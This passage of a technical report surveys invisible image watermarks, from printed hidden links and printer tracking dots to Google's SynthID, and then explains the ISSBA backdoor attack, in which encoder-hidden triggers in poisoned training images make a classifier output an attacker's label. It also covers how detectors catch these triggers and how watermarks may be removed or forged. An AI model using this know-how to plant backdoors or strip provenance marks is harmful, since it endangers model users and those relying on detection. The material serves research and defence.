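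In simulated tests with the corners shifted by up to 20 pixels, 2.0% of the bits were wrong, compared with 14.5% for a retrained StegaStamp. Jia and colleagues write that StegaStamp needs a white border to locate the picture, but the comparison is probably unfair because the test seems to have left out the separate detector that Tancik and colleagues had trained for this.

Zhao and colleagues later trained the same type of locator on marks from StegaStamp and from PIMoG, a system for screens. Neither encoder had been trained to make markers for this locator, and the researchers had also weakened StegaStamp's marks and removed their edges. The overlap was only 65% for StegaStamp and 74% for PIMoG, with or without simulated damage. On the same pictures, StegaStamp's type of detector reached 85% to 93%, and the researchers' own locator reached 88% to 97%. Markers made for the locator are therefore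 useful but not essential, at least in simulation.

### Aparecium: reading folded and curved prints

Four corners are enough to straighten a flat rectangle, but not a folded leaflet or a label around a bottle. The locator in *Aparecium* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead classifies each pixel as inside or outside the marked picture, so the marked area can have any outline. Software then crops the photo to that area and resizes it, without straightening it.

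Another part of the system therefore has to cope with the tilt. Aparecium turns a 196-bit message into a grey pattern the size of the cover image, then hides that pattern in the image. To read the message, one network recovers the pattern from the photo and another reads the bits from the pattern. Lei and colleagues first trained the networks that write and read the pattern, without any cover image. They tilted, rotated and shifted the patterns and erased up to a third of their area, so the reading network learned to handle these changes. They then trained the networks that hide, locate and recover the pattern. When they tried to train a single network to read the bits straight from the photo, it failed to learn.

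The locator was tested on photographs of both marked and unmarked pictures. The results suggest that it responds to the hidden mark and not simply to the outline of a picture against a wall.

They also compared Aparecium with the Shanghai system on prints 20 cm wide, cropping the photos by hand for the latter. The table gives bit accuracy.

| Camera position | Jia and colleagues | Aparecium |
|---|---|---|
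| 30 cm, straight on | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 90 cm, straight on | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 120 cm, straight on | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| 150 cm, straight on | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| 90 cm, at 60 degrees | 90.1% to 93.6% | 95.7% to 97.5% |

Aparecium's advantage is small when the picture is photographed from straight ahead and larger at steep angles. Its accuracy was also above 99% on circular, hexagonal and folded pictures, and 95.9% on curved ones. StegaStamp could not locate the mark precisely in these conditions. The Shanghai system worked on circular and hexagonal pictures, because those shapes left its patch intact, but not on curved or folded ones.

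Aparecium's marks had a PSNR of 33.5 dB, a change of about 5.4 grey levels, but they can leave bright spots in dark pictures. Making the marks this faint reduced their robustness. After a mixture of simulated distortions, 5.0% of the bits were wrong, compared with 1.4% for a stronger version at 26.1 dB.

*What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) describes newer systems for digital files, such as Watermark Anything and MaskWM, that both read a message and locate the region containing it. Tanvir and colleagues process the whole camera photo, so they don't need to search for the code, but this works only for pictures whose key the reader already has.

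### Links in printed logos

Logos are hard to mark because they have flat colours and their surroundings change. Many also have transparent backgrounds, so anything the encoder adds outside the logo is not printed.

Xue and colleagues gave their encoder a mask that confines the mark to the logo. They also penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle in flat areas. Because logos are simple, another module represents their features as combinations of a small set of basic patterns and suppresses whatever does not fit. The resulting marks lie mostly near the logo's edges, where the colour already changes sharply.

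Accuracy was 84.6% without any of these parts, and adding the mask raised it to 94.8%. Training on random backgrounds then raised it to 98.1% but lowered PSNR from 30.5 to 27.2 dB. Adding the extra module raised accuracy to 99.0% and PSNR to 31.6 dB, so most of its benefit was in image quality.

In the main simulated test, on 417 logos, the decoder read 99.83% of the bits correctly. In real photographs of 13 cm logos, the error rate was roughly 14 to 58 times higher. Accuracy was lowest, averaging about 90%, in photos taken from 15 cm away, which were blurred, and in photos taken at a 45-degree angle. At that average accuracy, if errors are independent, about one photo in five would fall below the 88% that a link needs.

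One component of the decoder helps separate the logo from its background, but these results still depend on cropping by hand. A shopper's phone would have to find the logo automatically on unfamiliar packaging.

### The risk of following a hidden link

Visible QR codes already hide where they lead, and criminals exploit this. The US Federal Trade Commission warns in *See a QR code parked somewhere?* (2026) that scammers cover the codes on parking meters with their own, which can lead to fake sites that steal money or personal information. Britain's fraud-reporting centre received more than 780 reports of QR scams in the year to April 2025, with losses of almost £3.5 million, according to Whittaker's *Major warning issued over car park QR code scams* (2025).

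*North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (FBI, 2026) describes more targeted attacks, in which a North Korean group emailed QR codes to think tanks and a strategic advisory firm. Scanning a code moves the victim from a work computer to a phone, which the employer's security software often does not monitor. The phone may then open a fake login page. Such attacks often end with the attacker stealing a session token, the data that keeps someone logged in, and using it to enter the account without passing its additional login checks.

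People are not good at spotting these traps. In *Gone Quishing*, Sharevski, Pieroni and colleagues (2022) showed 173 people an official-looking poster with a QR code for a digital vaccination passport. Two thirds chose to sign in with a Google or Facebook account, and only 14.5% skipped the sign-up. The participants thought they were joining a trial of the passport, so they may have been more trusting than passers-by.

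There is no documented case of fraud using an invisible code in a printed picture. One likely reason is that an ordinary phone camera app cannot read these codes. A victim would need an app with the matching decoder, and few people have one.

If such apps became common, a hidden link could be riskier than a QR code. A sticker over a QR code may have a visible edge, and a person can decide not to scan the code. A print with a different hidden link would look the same as the original, and an app that continuously searched the camera's view could find the link before the user knew it was there. Some artistic QR codes are already almost this hard to notice. Akram, Sood and colleagues (2026) note in *ALFA* that people can barely make out the individual squares.

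Hidden codes would also be harder to check automatically. Kopriva (2026) explains in *A phishing campaign with QR codes rendered using an HTML table* that email security tools look for images containing QR codes, but a tool looking for hidden codes would need a suitable detector for each system. Error correction gives no protection, because it confirms only that the phone has read the number correctly, not who put it there.

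Whoever runs StegaStamp's lookup service could vet new links and block harmful ones. The app could also show the web address and wait for the user's approval before opening it. The FBI advises people to verify a QR code's source separately, such as by contacting the sender, but someone looking at a poster may not know who added the link.

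## Invisible marks in daily use: printer tracking dots and SynthID

Hidden links in photographs are still mostly a research project, but two other kinds of invisible mark are in daily use. Most colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots that identify the machine, and Google adds a watermark called SynthID to the pictures its AI systems make. The dots have to be readable on paper, while SynthID has to survive changes to the image file, such as cropping and compression.

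### The yellow dots on colour prints

Each tracking dot is less than a millimetre across, and the printer repeats a small grid of them over the whole page. In October 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, published the code that Xerox used in its DocuColor printers. Its researchers had worked it out by comparing test pages that supporters sent in from different machines.

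The DocuColor grid has 15 columns and 8 rows. A dot stands for 1 and a gap for 0. Seven of the rows hold data, so each column can represent a number from 0 to 127. One column gives the minute of printing, so a page printed at 37 minutes past the hour has dots in that column in the rows for 32, 4 and 1. Other columns give the hour, day, month and year, and four give the printer's serial number, with two digits in each.

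The remaining row and column hold check dots, which the printer sets so that each row and each column of data has an odd number of dots. If dirt hides one data dot, one row and one column will have an even number, and the missing dot is where they cross. This repairs only one error per grid, whereas StegaStamp's check bits repair about five. But the page carries many copies of the grid, so a reader can take the majority value at each position.

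Yellow toner is hard to see on white paper because it mainly absorbs blue light, which adds little to how bright a surface looks. In the standard formula for screens, blue supplies about 7% of the brightness of white. Under a blue lamp, the dots look dark because they absorb the light while the paper around them reflects it.

The dots also avoid most of the damage that printing does to a residual, because the printer places them directly on the page as marks of toner rather than reproducing them as part of a picture. Investigators can use a flatbed scanner, which avoids tilt and glare. A phone photo of a whole page would probably lose many of the dots, because they are tiny and JPEG files usually store colour in less detail than brightness.

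The 2005 result covered one product line. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a broader survey by Timo Richter and Stephan Escher, who analysed 1,286 prints from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers. They found previously unknown types of pattern and wrote software that reads the dots automatically. The patterns encode the manufacturer, the printer's serial number, and the date and time of printing. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so part of the sample may come from older machines.

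### Help for investigators, danger for sources

Police often need to know where a document came from, for example when someone has forged an identity card. Small mechanical flaws in a printer leave some accidental evidence in the print, but *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) notes that suitable signatures of this kind are difficult to find. Tracking dots give the printer's serial number directly. They were originally meant to catch counterfeiters, according to The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018).

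A serial number identifies only the machine, so investigators still need sales records or an office's print logs to identify a person. In the best-known case, Reality Winner, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a secret report about a Russian cyberattack in 2017 and leaked it to the news site The Intercept, which published a scan. The dots were still readable in the published scan, and outside researchers used them to find that the report was printed on 9 May 2017 at 6:20.

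The Register credits the dots with helping to catch her, but the FBI's affidavit does not mention them. According to the affidavit, the NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report, and a check of their work computers found that only Winner had been in email contact with the news site. The dots could have confirmed this.

Critics object that the dots mark everyone's pages and that few people know about them. When Richter and Escher asked manufacturers about the technology, most declined to comment. One referred them to Germany's central bank and to an anti-counterfeiting group of central banks, but neither could explain it. The European Parliament has discussed the dots, and TU Dresden quotes the conclusion that they "might violate the right to protection of personal data". Richter argues that people must be free to expose wrongdoing at a company or government body. To protect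 such people, the Dresden software can also scramble the dots.

Printer tracking dots were originally meant to catch counterfeiters, which does not obviously require marking every page. A printer that marked only pages resembling banknotes would serve that purpose with much less surveillance, but it would not help trace a forged letter.

### How SynthID marks a picture

Google announced SynthID in 2023 to help people tell whether AI made a picture. As *SynthID-Image* explains, an encoder adds the mark after the generator finishes the picture. Some other watermarks are added during generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the mark to one generator. Google wanted a single watermark for all its present and future generators, so that one decoder could check all their pictures.

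The mark also carries a message, which can distinguish between generators or between companies that use the system. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. The pattern depends on the picture, and the developers trained the encoder so that a pattern copied from one picture would be unlikely to work on another.

The decoder outputs one value for each bit of the message and another for whether a mark is present. Most users need only the value for presence, much as a backdoored model only has to detect its trigger.

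### How the detector decides

The decoder outputs a score, and Google has to choose how high that score must be for the detector to report a mark. Lowering this threshold lets the detector find more marked pictures but raises its false positive rate, the share of unmarked pictures it wrongly reports as marked.

Developers of other watermarks often set the threshold by assuming that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture are random, like fair coin tosses. With a 100-bit mark, a threshold of 66 matching bits would then give a false positive rate of just under 0.1%. However, bits from real pictures do not behave this way, so the true rate can be quite different.

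Google's developers instead compare the score with the scores of pictures they know to be unmarked. For n such pictures, they calculate

p₀ = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture someone is checking. Then p₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the limit is 0.1%, the detector reports a mark. The developers make a similar calculation with marked pictures, counting those that score at least as low. If neither result is small, the score is plausible for both a marked and an unmarked picture, and the detector can decline to answer.

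This method keeps the false positive rate within the chosen limit without any assumption about coin tosses, as long as the pictures people check resemble those in the comparison set. If users upload a very different kind of picture, such as scanned documents, the real rate could be higher until Google updates the set.

### Robustness and image quality

Google tested SynthID-O and several other systems on 10,000 photographs. The researchers damaged the pictures in 30 ways, including rotation, compression, noise and added text. They set each system's threshold so that the false positive rate averaged 0.1% under the most severe damage. With damage of random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked pictures. The table shows the share detected with each kind of damage at its most severe. Watermark Anything is one of the systems that can also locate a marked region.

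| Damage at full strength | SynthID-O | StegaStamp | Watermark Anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of quality | 99.99% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Spatial changes | 99.97% | 15% to 16% | 76.0% |
| Combinations | 98.1% | 27% to 28% | 56.0% |
| Average of all 30 | 99.7% | 67% | 83.4% |

StegaStamp can read photographed prints, but its score for spatial changes in Google's test was low, probably because the test included rotations and flips and seems to have used the decoder alone. That decoder was trained only on moderate tilts, and in normal use a second network finds and straightens the print first.

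The results also show how much easier detection is than reading a message. Under the most severe damage, SynthID-O's decoder read 98.1% of the message bits correctly. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right only about 7% of the time, since 0.981¹³⁶ is roughly 0.07. Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but it would still be far below the 99.7% of pictures in which the decoder detected a mark. (The test did not use error correction, which would help.)

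To compare image quality, Google asked outside raters to look for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated pictures and collected 10,000 ratings for each system. The researchers included ten pictures with obvious flaws and excluded raters who missed too many of them. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp the most.

In a stricter test among themselves, the developers compared the original and marked versions side by side, zoomed in, and tried to pick the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Logos, pencil drawings and black-and-white photographs were among the hardest pictures to mark invisibly.

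All these figures come from Google's own tests of the partner version. The version in Google's products may perform differently.

### The missing test on paper

*SynthID-Image* describes no test in which anyone printed a marked picture and photographed it. For their tests, the researchers chose damage that a phone or a social media app could easily cause, such as filters, crops and compression. A screenshot is an easier case than a photograph because it copies the pixels from the screen's memory, although it may resize and compress them.

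Google's paper has no figure comparable to StegaStamp's accuracy on prints, so it doesn't show whether SynthID would survive on a poster or in a magazine. SynthID-O did well on severe combinations of digital damage, which gives some reason for optimism, but the failure of RoSteALS on prints showed that success on files is a poor guide to success in print.

### What an attacker knows

Google's developers also considered deliberate attacks. An attacker can try to remove a mark so that an AI-generated picture passes as a photograph. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that some websites already claim to remove SynthID marks. An attacker can also forge a mark, for instance to make a genuine photograph look fake.

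An attacker who has the encoder and decoder is much more dangerous than one who can only submit pictures and see the results. Google keeps both networks private. It does not claim perfect security, and its main goal is to make large-scale attacks by outsiders impractical.

Google can update the SynthID decoder when it finds a weakness, but it cannot change the marks in pictures that people have already shared, so a flaw in an old encoder lasts as long as its pictures are in use. Google has also explored keeping a database of compact descriptions of the pictures its systems generate. A detector could then require both a valid mark and a match in the database, which would make a false result less likely.

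### Who can check which pictures in late 2026

By May 2026 Google had put invisible marks in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Many of its AI pictures also had a visible mark. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that users have been able to remove the visible mark since August 2026, while the invisible one stays. Once the visible mark is removed, viewers need a detector to find out where the picture came from.

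On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to users worldwide. Its announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), refers to Google AI and "tools from our industry partners". The website's front page lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's models are due to follow "soon".

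Some lists are longer because they include every company that has agreed to use SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, July 2026) named Apple and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as partners, but neither was on the detector's list in October. Others are shorter because they describe different tools. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) explains that the checking feature in Google's Gemini app recognises only marks from Google's AI, and OpenAI's website recognises only OpenAI's. The Nvidia entry may matter little for still pictures, since Google described that partnership as covering video from Nvidia's Cosmos models.

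Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The site limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. These rules probably also protect the watermark, because *SynthID-Image* lists restricted access to the detector as a defence.

### How often a positive result is wrong

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong about many of the pictures it flags, if few of the pictures people check have a mark. Let b be the share of checked pictures that are marked, t the share of marked pictures that the detector finds, and f the false positive rate. The share of positive results that are correct is

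t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's services, according to Rijo. Google has not published error rates for the public detector, so this example uses t = 99.72% and f = 0.1%, the figures from Google's tests of SynthID-O under severe damage.

| Share of pictures with a mark | Marks found | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
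|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99,720 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,972 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows, but the last row has 999 unmarked pictures for every marked one, so even a small false positive rate produces as many false alarms as correct detections. A journalist checking a suspicious picture is probably closer to the first row. A company screening every picture in a large archive of old photographs could be in the last row or below it, and would need a much lower false positive rate. At a rate of one in a million, the last row would have only one false alarm, and 99.9% of positive results would be correct.

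The public detector may well have a rate that low. Its FAQ describes detections in unmarked content as very rare and advises users to gather more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

A correct positive result can also mislead, because the mark may mean that an AI system only edited the picture rather than generated it. A genuine news photograph may carry the mark because someone used an AI tool to tidy the background.

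### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A picture without a detectable mark may be a genuine photograph, or it may come from an AI system that did not use SynthID when it made the picture. Heavy editing may also have weakened the mark. Google's developers also considered leaving some pictures unmarked, such as those that are almost a single colour, because a mark is hard to hide in them.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 AI-generated pictures, and 400 of the AI pictures come from systems the detector covers. At the same accuracy as before, the detector finds the mark in 399 of those 400. It finds no mark in about 1,600 pictures, about 600 of them AI-generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to about 38%, which is far from proof that it is genuine.

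A better decoder would hardly change this, because even one that detected every mark would miss the 600 pictures from other systems. Wider adoption would help much more, although people who want to deceive could still choose a generator that adds no mark.

### The EU's duty to mark AI-generated images

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires companies that supply image generators to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The same duty covers AI-generated sound, video and text. It does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material.

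The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators on the market by that date until 2 February 2027 to comply. Google announced in July 2026 that it was signing the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, as Massin reports.

The law requires the marking to be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a particular kind of mark or set a test for printed pictures. A supplier could also use metadata in the picture's file, which is easy to add but is lost when someone prints the picture.

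Regulators who check only the watermark could miss a problem elsewhere in the system. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor in one component of an image generator can defeat a watermark that is robust on its own. On average, the detector still found the watermark in 94.4% of ordinary marked pictures but missed it in 94.6% of those with the trigger. The study tested three watermarks that generators build in as they create a picture, but did not test SynthID.

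## The same kind of encoder used as a backdoor trigger

The bright corner in the BadNets digits and the yellow note on the stop sign were visible, so anyone looking through the training images could have found them. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, an attack that uses an encoder built like StegaStamp's to hide a short string in some of the training images. A classifier trained on those images gives the attacker's label to almost any picture that carries the string.

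### How a hidden string becomes a trigger

The attacker first trains an encoder and a decoder together, much as Tancik and colleagues did. The loss has the same four parts, which penalise visible changes and unreadable messages. However, Li and colleagues do not mention a distortion layer.

The attacker then chooses a target label and a string to represent it, such as the label's name, its number or random characters. The attacker no longer needs the decoder, but uses the encoder to write this string into some of the training images and relabels those images with the target label.

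Suppose the target label is "goldfish". The training set now contains pictures of dogs, teapots and lorries that are labelled "goldfish" and share only the encoder's faint residual. As with the bright corner in BadNets, a classifier trained on this set learns to output "goldfish" whenever it detects the residual. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs a new picture through the same encoder with the same string.

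Li and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can alter some of the training data and later submit pictures to the finished model. This attacker knows nothing about the network's design and cannot interfere with its training or operation. Someone who publishes a free dataset or sells labelled images could be such an attacker. Even if the trigger is invisible, a person checking the data can see that a dog has been wrongly labelled as a goldfish.

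### A different pattern in every picture

Li and colleagues call a trigger sample-specific if no two pictures receive the same one. Let G(x) be the poisoned version of picture x, and T(G(x)) the trigger it contains. The attack is sample-specific if

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) for every pair of different pictures xᵢ and xⱼ.

The blended attack, an older method, uses the same trigger pattern t in every picture. It produces G(x) = (1 − λ)x + λt, where x is the original picture and λ sets the strength of the pattern. ISSBA's encoder computes the residual from both the picture and the string, so the same string produces different patterns in different pictures.

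The definition concerns only the pixels, so two residuals can differ at every pixel and still share a feature that a network recognises. They must share one for the classifier to have something to learn.

### Results on objects and faces

The first test used 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 500 training images per class. The second used faces of 100 celebrities, with 380 images of each split between training and testing. In both, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier from 2015. For comparison, they repeated the tests with a white square in the corner as the trigger, and with the same square at 10% strength.

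| Training data | Clean accuracy, objects | Attack success, objects | Clean accuracy, faces | Attack success, faces | PSNR, objects and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 85.8% | – | 97.3% | – | – |
| White square | 85.9% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 25.6 and 25.6 dB |
| Faint square | 85.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% | 45.8 and 45.7 dB |
| ISSBA | 85.5% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 27.2 and 28.7 dB |

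ISSBA worked about as well as the visible square and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also worked with three other target labels and with another classifier, VGG-16, where the attack success rate was 98.6% on objects and 100% on faces.

The PSNR column is a poor guide to what people would notice. The faint square has the best PSNR because it covers less than 1% of the image, but Li and colleagues describe it as quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds. ISSBA changes pixels across the whole image, by an average of about 11 grey levels in pictures of objects and 9 in pictures of faces. That is close to StegaStamp's 9.6, and StegaStamp's marks can show in smooth areas. Li and colleagues judged their poisoned images natural-looking but did not report a viewing test, so people may be able to see the changes.

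With the poisoning rate lowered to 2%, the attack success rate was still above 95% on both datasets. But 2% of 100,000 training images is 2,000, all moved into a class that should hold 500. The target class would be about five times as large as the others, and at a 10% poisoning rate more than twenty times as large. Anyone who counted the labels in a supposedly balanced dataset would notice, although the excess would be easier to miss where class sizes naturally vary.

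All these tests used image files. Li and colleagues did not print or photograph any of their triggers.

### Does the classifier learn the string or the encoder's trace?

Li and colleagues describe the backdoor as a link between the string and the target label. But every marked image in the training set carried the same string, and the other images carried none, so the classifier could have learned to recognise any image marked by the encoder, regardless of the string. Three of their experiments help narrow down what it learned.

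In the first experiment, Li and colleagues added the residual made for one test picture to a different picture. The attack success rate on objects fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the classifier was evidently responding to how the residual fitted the picture, not just to a texture the encoder always adds. On faces, swapped residuals still worked 98.1% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because faces resemble one another. They had also aligned and cropped the faces, so eyes and mouths were in roughly the same places and the encoder probably produced similar residuals.

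The attack also worked with encoders trained on the other dataset. An encoder trained on faces gave an attack success rate of 99.4% on objects, and one trained on objects gave 99.5% on faces. An attacker can therefore reuse an encoder on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In each case, though, the same encoder marked both the training images and the test images, so these experiments didn't test whether a classifier poisoned with one encoder's marks would respond to another's.

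The third experiment used 1,000 everyday photographs from another collection and 1,000 images of random pixels, all unlike the training data. With the trigger added, the attack success rate was at least 99.9% on both sets. This suggests that the trigger works without a recognisable object, but the evidence is weakened because Li and colleagues do not report how often the random images received the target label without the trigger. A classifier that has seen the target label on a tenth of its training images might favour that label when it can recognise nothing.

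All of these experiments used the same string, so they can't show whether the classifier learned the string or the trace the encoder leaves. A direct test would use the same encoder to write a different string into the same pictures. If the classifier still gave the target label, it would have learned the trace. This seems more likely, because the classifier never had to tell strings apart in training. In that case, a picture carrying a harmless hidden link from the same encoder would also trigger the backdoor.

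Triggers may be fragile partly because ISSBA's classifier is trained on intact triggers, whereas StegaStamp's decoder is trained on damaged pictures. The classifier can therefore rely on any regularity that separates marked from unmarked files, including fine detail that a printer would destroy.

### Why four early defences missed it

In 2020 most defences looked for something that all poisoned images had in common. Li and colleagues tested ISSBA against several defences and argue that this is why it got past them.

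**Neural Cleanse** examines the finished model. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every picture. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor. With the two square triggers, the search recovered something like the original square. With ISSBA, it found meaningless patterns, and in the ResNet-18 tests the warning score was lower than for the squares. On VGG-16 trained on faces, ISSBA had the highest score of the three attacks, so Neural Cleanse might have raised an alarm, but it still did not recover the trigger.

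**STRIP** checks pictures as they arrive by overlaying other images on a suspicious picture and comparing the model's answers. The answers vary for an ordinary picture, but a fixed trigger tends to survive the overlay and keep producing the same label. ISSBA's residual fits one particular picture, so an overlay disturbs it, and the answers varied more than with the square triggers.

**SentiNet** uses heat maps of the areas that most influence the model's answer and looks for an area that recurs across pictures. It found the squares easily, but ISSBA's residual covers the whole picture, so there was no compact area for it to find.

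**Fine-pruning** tries to repair the model by removing neurons (the network's computing units) that stay inactive on ordinary pictures, assuming that the backdoor uses them. After Li and colleagues removed 20% of the neurons in the pruned layer, the faint square's attack success rate fell below 10%, while ISSBA's stayed above 95%. They suggest that a simple pattern shared by all images needs only a few neurons of its own, and that a pattern that varies between images is harder to separate from normal recognition.

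The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because ISSBA's pattern differed from the squares both in varying between pictures and in covering the whole picture. Li and colleagues added a useful control only for SentiNet, in which the same faint pattern covered every picture. That pattern showed up consistently in the heat maps, which supports their explanation for SentiNet.

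The face results are evidence against the idea that the other defences failed because the trigger varied from image to image. Residuals were almost interchangeable between faces, so the trigger behaved much like a shared one, yet STRIP and fine-pruning did no better on faces. The trigger probably evaded them partly because its signal was spread thinly over the whole picture.

### Detectors that find ISSBA

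Some later detectors look for traces of a trigger in the picture itself, without examining the classifier. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the same mathematical step as JPEG compression to split pictures into coarse and fine wave patterns. The fine patterns are weak in natural photographs because colours mostly change gradually. All the triggers they examined made the fine patterns stronger.

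They trained a detector on clean pictures and on copies with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays. The training data contained no real triggers, but the detector found 98.5% of triggered pictures on average. On one set of small images, a detector that used raw pixels found between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

The method can also produce many false alarms. Judging by the published accuracies, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean pictures in that set of small images and about 12% of clean traffic signs. A detector trained on the small images and applied to traffic signs without adjustment flagged about 63% of the clean signs. A defender therefore needs clean examples of the kind of picture the system will receive.

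ISSBA was not among the triggers in that study, but Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) later ran the detector on it in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*. Accuracy was 94.8% on traffic signs and 85.3% on faces, where guessing would give 50%. The encoder therefore leaves a trace that software can find without knowing the string. There is also a lot for a detector to find, since on traffic signs ISSBA changed about 91% of pixel values, and changed 39% of all values by five grey levels or more.

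Zhong and colleagues also made a trigger that changed fewer than 1% of pixel values in the traffic signs, each by a single grey level. It fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time, and the frequency detector did no better than guessing. They assumed a stronger attacker, who controls the training process. A trigger that faint would have very little chance of surviving printing and photographing.

Other detectors examine how a classifier trained on the suspicious data responds to each image. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compares nine of them on ISSBA, including the method it introduces, AGPD, which examines how small changes in the classifier's internal activity would alter its output. The table gives results for six of the nine on two sets of images, an easier one where the classifier's clean accuracy was 92.9% and a harder one where it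 was 56.0%. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| AGPD | 99.6%, 0.04% | 99.9%, 0.04% |
| SCAn | 97.3%, 0.01% | 59.1%, 0.00% |
| CD | 91.3%, 3.8% | 88.1%, 20.9% |
| STRIP | 77.4%, 11.7% | 99.96%, 11.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 27.1%, 0.15% | 14.0%, 0.19% |
| Beatrix | 10.3%, 8.5% | 0.5%, 8.7% |

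In the later test, STRIP detected most of the poisoned images but also flagged more than a tenth of the clean ones. This is surprising after the 2020 results, although Li and colleagues had shown only that ISSBA was harder for STRIP to detect than the squares were, not that it escaped detection.

SCAn looks for a label whose images fall into two distinct groups inside the network, such as real goldfish and mislabelled dogs. In a variant of the attack that gives each class a different wrong label, SCAn found none of the poisoned images, probably because no single label stands out. AGPD found 98.1% of them.

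Detection rates also depend heavily on how the defender trains the classifier. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) describes a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the network's errors. This raised the share of ISSBA's poisoned images that Beatrix found from 35.7% to 100%, with 5% of clean images also flagged. Since few of the images were poisoned, about half of those flagged were clean. Another detector, AC, found 91% of the poisoned images even with ordinary training, although it had found none in the 2023 comparison.

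Even a high detection rate leaves some poisoned images behind. If 2,000 of 100,000 images were poisoned, CD, at its rates on the easier images in the table, would remove about 1,830 poisoned images and 3,700 clean ones, leaving about 170 poisoned images. It is unclear whether those would be enough to plant a working backdoor.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that detectors can also fail when some classes are much larger than others. In a test with a visible trigger on handwritten digits, the detector SCALE-UP flagged 17.5% of clean images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 84.3% when it was 100 times the size. Their own method judges each image separately. It adds random noise J times and averages the largest change in the predicted probability of any label:

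Δ = (1/J) Σ maxᵧ |pᵧ(x) − pᵧ(x + εⱼ)|,

where pᵧ is the probability of label y and εⱼ is the noise in round j. A low value is suspicious, because a working trigger tends to hold the answer steady. The method sets its threshold from clean images, much as Google does for SynthID. It depends on triggers that withstand noise, so an attacker who toughens a trigger for use with a camera may also make it easier to detect.

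Several detectors now find nearly all of ISSBA's poisoned images under favourable conditions. The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues is therefore too pessimistic about ISSBA when it concludes that many classic defences work against reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers. Detectors still struggle with newer triggers, however. *IU* (2026) presents an invisible attack with many target labels and tests it against several detectors, most of which had an AUROC of 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

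### From the last bit of a pixel to vision-language models

Before ISSBA, a different team had already used steganography for a backdoor. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, hid triggers in the least significant bit of each colour value. Each value has eight bits, and flipping the last one changes the value by one level, so 10000110 (134) becomes 10000111 (135). If the attacker fills the last bit of every value with random-looking data, about half the values change, which gives a PSNR of about 51 dB. People cannot see this change, but a network can learn to detect it.

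Whether these triggers are "sample-specific" depends on what counts as the trigger. The changes differ between pictures, because a bit that already has the right value stays as it is. But the last bits end up the same in every poisoned picture, so the network has a fixed pattern to learn. The experiments used four standard collections of digital images, not photographs of printed triggers. JPEG compression alone would scramble most of the last bits, and camera noise would scramble the rest.

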